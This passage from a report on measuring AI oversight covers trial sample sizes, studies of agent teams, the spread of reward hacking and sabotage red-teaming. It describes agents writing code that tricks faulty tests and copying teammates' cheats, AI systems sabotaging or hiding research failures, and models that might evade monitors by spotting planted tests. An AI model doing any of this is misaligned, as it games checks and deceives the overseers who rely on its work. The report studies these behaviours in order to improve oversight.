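Suppose the comparison group has *N* incidents, and the monitor reduces incidents by a proportion *d*, so that *d* = 0.2 means a fall of 20%. Both groups have the same number of sessions. The required *N* follows in four steps:

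1. The monitored group has (1 − *d*)*N* incidents, so the difference between the groups is *dN*.
2. Counts vary by chance. If incidents happen independently, the variance of each count is about equal to the count itself. The variance of the difference is then *N* + (1 − *d*)*N* = (2 − *d*)*N*, and its standard deviation is the square root of that.
3. At the 5% significance level, a difference counts as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. A monitor with no effect would pass this test only 5% of the time. For an effective monitor to pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total.
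4. Setting *dN* equal to 2.8 × √((2 − *d*)*N*) and solving for *N* gives

*N* = 7.84(2 − *d*) / *d*²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Medical researchers use the same formula, written in terms of rates, to plan trials of vaccines, as in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*.

For a 20% fall, *N* is 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 353 incidents. If one session in 10,000 leads to an incident, the company needs about 3.5 million sessions in each group.

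| Fall to detect | Incidents in comparison group | Sessions per group, at one incident per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 0.5 million |
| 20% | 353 | 3.5 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 15 million |
| 5% | 6,115 | 61 million |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many sessions. A popular coding agent could quickly accumulate the number of sessions required in the first few rows, but the city in the earlier example, with 860 benefit decisions a month, could not.

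By the same arithmetic, the US government could probably have tested its trucking mandate. Carriers with 20 trucks or fewer had about 650 crashes a week before the mandate began. If the forecast benefit had all come from these carriers, their crashes would have fallen by 5.5%, and detecting that takes about 5,000 crashes in the comparison group. If a lottery had let half of these carriers comply later, that half would have had 5,000 crashes in about 16 weeks. If fleets of up to 1,000 trucks had shared the benefit, the expected fall of 2.5% would have taken about 36 weeks to detect. Both estimates are slightly too short, since crashes at the same firm are not fully independent. A lottery would also have reduced the problem of missing mileage data, because two large random groups would have driven about the same distance unless the devices changed how far drivers went.

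#### When customers differ

Incidents are also not independent when some customers do much riskier work than others. If the company draws lots for customers instead of single sessions, it may by chance put several risky customers in one group. Trials that draw lots for whole villages have the same problem, and *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* uses a longer formula to deal with it. With equal numbers of sessions per customer, the formula becomes

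customers per group = 1 + 7.84 × [(2 − *d*)/*m* + *k*²(1 + (1 − *d*)²)] / *d*²

Here *m* is the expected number of incidents per customer without the monitor, and *k* is how much customers' true incident rates vary, as a fraction of the average rate. A Tanzanian trial, *Alternative community-led intervention to improve uptake of cataract surgery services*, assumed a *k* of 0.4 for differences between wards, the local areas it randomized.

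With the same *k* and 100,000 sessions per customer, the coding company would need 88 customers in each group to detect a 20% fall. That is 8.8 million sessions instead of 3.5 million. Collecting ten times as many sessions from each customer would reduce the 88 only to 56, so recruiting more customers helps much more than watching the same ones for longer.

#### Deciding what to do with the result

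A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that a monitor is useless. The company can avoid arguing about this later if it writes down, before the test, what it will do for each possible result. The table assumes 353 incidents in the comparison group and does not account for differences between customers.

| Incidents with the monitor | Change (95% confidence interval) | Decision agreed beforehand |
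|---|---|---|
| 280 | −21% (−32% to −7%) | Keep the monitor |
| 320 | −9% (−22% to +5%) | Extend the test |
| 345 | −2% (−16% to +13%) | Drop or redesign it, because a 20% fall is now implausible |

The company should also decide in advance when it will check the totals. If it checks every week and stops at the first good result, it has many opportunities to get one by chance.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

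Laboratory experiments need far fewer runs because researchers can choose tasks on which failures are common. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data would by itself bring the average to $1,445. The safety score was the share of cases the program caught among 100 patients the agents had not seen, so a team could not improve its score by reporting that it had been careful.

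Teams generally did worse than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two less capable models. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a company cannot assume that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

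The researchers then tried different kinds of oversight, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement. In some runs, no coder could finish a piece of work until a reviewer had approved it. The reviewer was the manager, another coder or an agent with no other job. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. A log of these projects would have shown that reviewers had approved all the finished work.

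In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, but left Opus 4.6 eight points behind a single agent on the news task. Each measure also helped by itself, but less consistently.

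Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had found that it missed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The same adjustment hardly changed the specification's 15-point benefit, so the specification probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

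This explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's performance, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. Safety and cost conflict by design, so a program that treated everybody would have had a perfect safety score. The experiment shows how to make a team balance safety and cost as a single agent does, which may not be the right balance. All the models were versions of Claude.

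#### When agents copy rejected work

A reviewer that catches nearly every violation may still not prevent the next one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested AI agents on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and not to write code that tricked the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's sample size, main outcome and predictions in advance. In most of the experiments, AI readers checked each suspected cheat without knowing what the agent had seen.

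Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved just one of 172 cheats, which is almost perfect oversight by the usual measure. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw them (59 of 172) then cheated.

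Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is fair compared with the 7% who cheated alone, but rejection did make some difference. In one direct comparison, cheating fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Other agents seem to take both permission and a working method from an accepted cheat, and they still get the method from a rejected one. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, but Vaid did not test this.

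The timing of warnings also mattered. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test cut that to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

This spread of cheating between agents complicates the lottery in step three. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a company monitored only half the agents on a team, the unmonitored half could spread cheating to the monitored half and hide the monitor's benefit. The company would have to assign whole teams by lottery, which would require the larger samples given by the longer formula.

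The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary software work because every problem had a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. The cheating also did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

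### Measuring oversight of AI research

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, where a fault that nobody notices could end up in the next model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following this change. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Three of the metrics come close to measuring results:

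- **Red-teaming.** The company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of its working environment, and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt.
- **Retrospectives.** The company takes a random sample of the code and analyses that AI produced, and records how many had defects, how serious they were, when someone found them and how much review each piece of work had received.
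- **Subversion incidents.** The company counts real attempts by AI systems to undermine its research, such as hiding a failed experiment, and rates their severity.

Chan and colleagues consider all three fairly hard to carry out, and each can mislead by itself. Better monitoring, for instance, can find more incidents even if AI systems misbehave less. Red-teaming can help correct for this. Suppose a company's oversight catches 40% of planted sabotage and six real attempts this year, for an estimated total of about 15 real attempts. If it catches 80% of planted sabotage and ten real attempts next year, the estimate falls to 12 or 13, even though the company recorded more attempts. But the correction works only if real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage, and a model that tries to avoid detection may be harder to catch.

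Retrospectives have the same weakness as the city's comparison of long and short reviews, because companies are likely to review their riskiest changes most closely. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of its routine changes get extra review.

#### Numbers without a threshold

A company needs to decide what it will do if one of these numbers gets worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that nobody has said which values would mean the risk is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish metrics on how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level at which it would slow down.

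The proposed alternative is an oral examination, in which an auditor chooses a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if they would fail on only 5%, the auditor needs 90 audits for the same chance.

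Bodkin and colleagues also studied how people review code in public AI projects. Among changes with no detectable use of AI, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026, but comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. For changes that did use AI, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before on far more work. A company that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the drop in comments per line. The drop might also reflect cleaner code or better automatic checks, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

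The criticism about thresholds is sound, because a metric that never triggers a decision cannot reduce harm. But whether staff can explain their work is also an intermediate measure. No company has tried these audits yet, so nobody has shown that research teams that pass them produce fewer serious faults. A pilot could check this by counting the defects later found in the audited projects. Companies could also set thresholds for measures closer to harm. For example, a company could commit to pausing automated research if its oversight caught fewer than 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage.

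### When the harm is too rare to count

These tests work only if the harm happens often enough to count. Nobody would wait for even one catastrophe before deciding whether a safeguard works. Some argue that, for the worst risks, regulators can only require companies to follow good procedures and hope that these help.

Research on regulation offers some support for this view. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three kinds of rule and the conditions that suit each:

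| Kind of rule | What a firm must do | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Meet a limit, for example on emissions | The government can measure the outcome cheaply |
| Technology | Use particular equipment or methods | Firms are alike and their technology changes slowly |
| Management | Plan how to find and control its own risks, and usually carry out the plan | Outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ |

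*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) puts AI in the bottom row. Its uses are too varied for a standard design, and many of its harms are hard to define or hard for an outsider to monitor. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) says firms would struggle to show that they had lowered the risk of catastrophe, because such accidents are complex and rare.

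Outcome rules can also fail through the false records and displacement this report has described. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* includes an example of each. Volkswagen used false records to evade US emissions limits for seven years. Displacement occurred under an early US rule on child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers met the standard, but many adults found the containers so hard to open that they left them open, which made poisoning more likely.

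These are good reasons to write process rules, but not to judge them only by whether companies follow them. A regulator can require a risk plan and still measure whether harm falls. The best evidence for process rules comes from measuring harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies finding that toxic air pollution fell in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for contamination.

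Process rules also need capable enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer argue that in most cases a government has to check both the plan and whether the firm carries it out. They cite a 2002 government review that found US meat and poultry inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate food safety plans. If a regulator holds firms only to the plans they choose to make, firms may plan less so they can avoid expensive commitments. An AI company that must fix every danger it finds has a similar incentive to search less thoroughly.

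#### Substitutes for counting catastrophes

Regulators and companies can measure other things before any catastrophe occurs, most obviously near misses. If near misses are 100 times as common as actual incidents, the coding company could detect a 20% fall in them with 35,000 sessions in each group, instead of the 3.5 million needed for incidents. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a study of rules for industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, warns that near misses may be too weakly related to major accidents to serve as legal limits, but suggests that regulators can use them to track the effects of their rules.

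Planting faults directly tests whether oversight would catch a dangerous act, but it does not measure how often an AI system would attempt one without being told to. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A company can also use an intermediate outcome if it has validated that outcome against real harm. For example, it could test several versions of its monitor and check whether the ones that catch more planted faults also lead to fewer lost files. If this held across repeated tests, the company could use planted faults to judge later versions without waiting for millions of sessions.

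All three substitutes become less reliable as the harm becomes less like past harms. Researchers can validate a measure only against harms that occur, and most lost files are lost by mistake. A catastrophe might instead come from a capable model that hides its actions, behaves well when little is at stake and recognises planted faults as tests. Near misses could then fall to zero either because the oversight worked or because the model had learned to avoid it. A clean record would not show which explanation was right, just as Waymo's early record of no fatal crashes was weak evidence that its cars were less deadly than human drivers.

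For that part of the risk, process rules may be the best option available, but the case for them depends on reasoning about how they should work, not on measured results. Tests on common harms can still identify bad rules, because failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. If reviewers miss most of the accidental errors in ordinary code, we have little reason to expect them to catch sabotage that a model is trying to hide.
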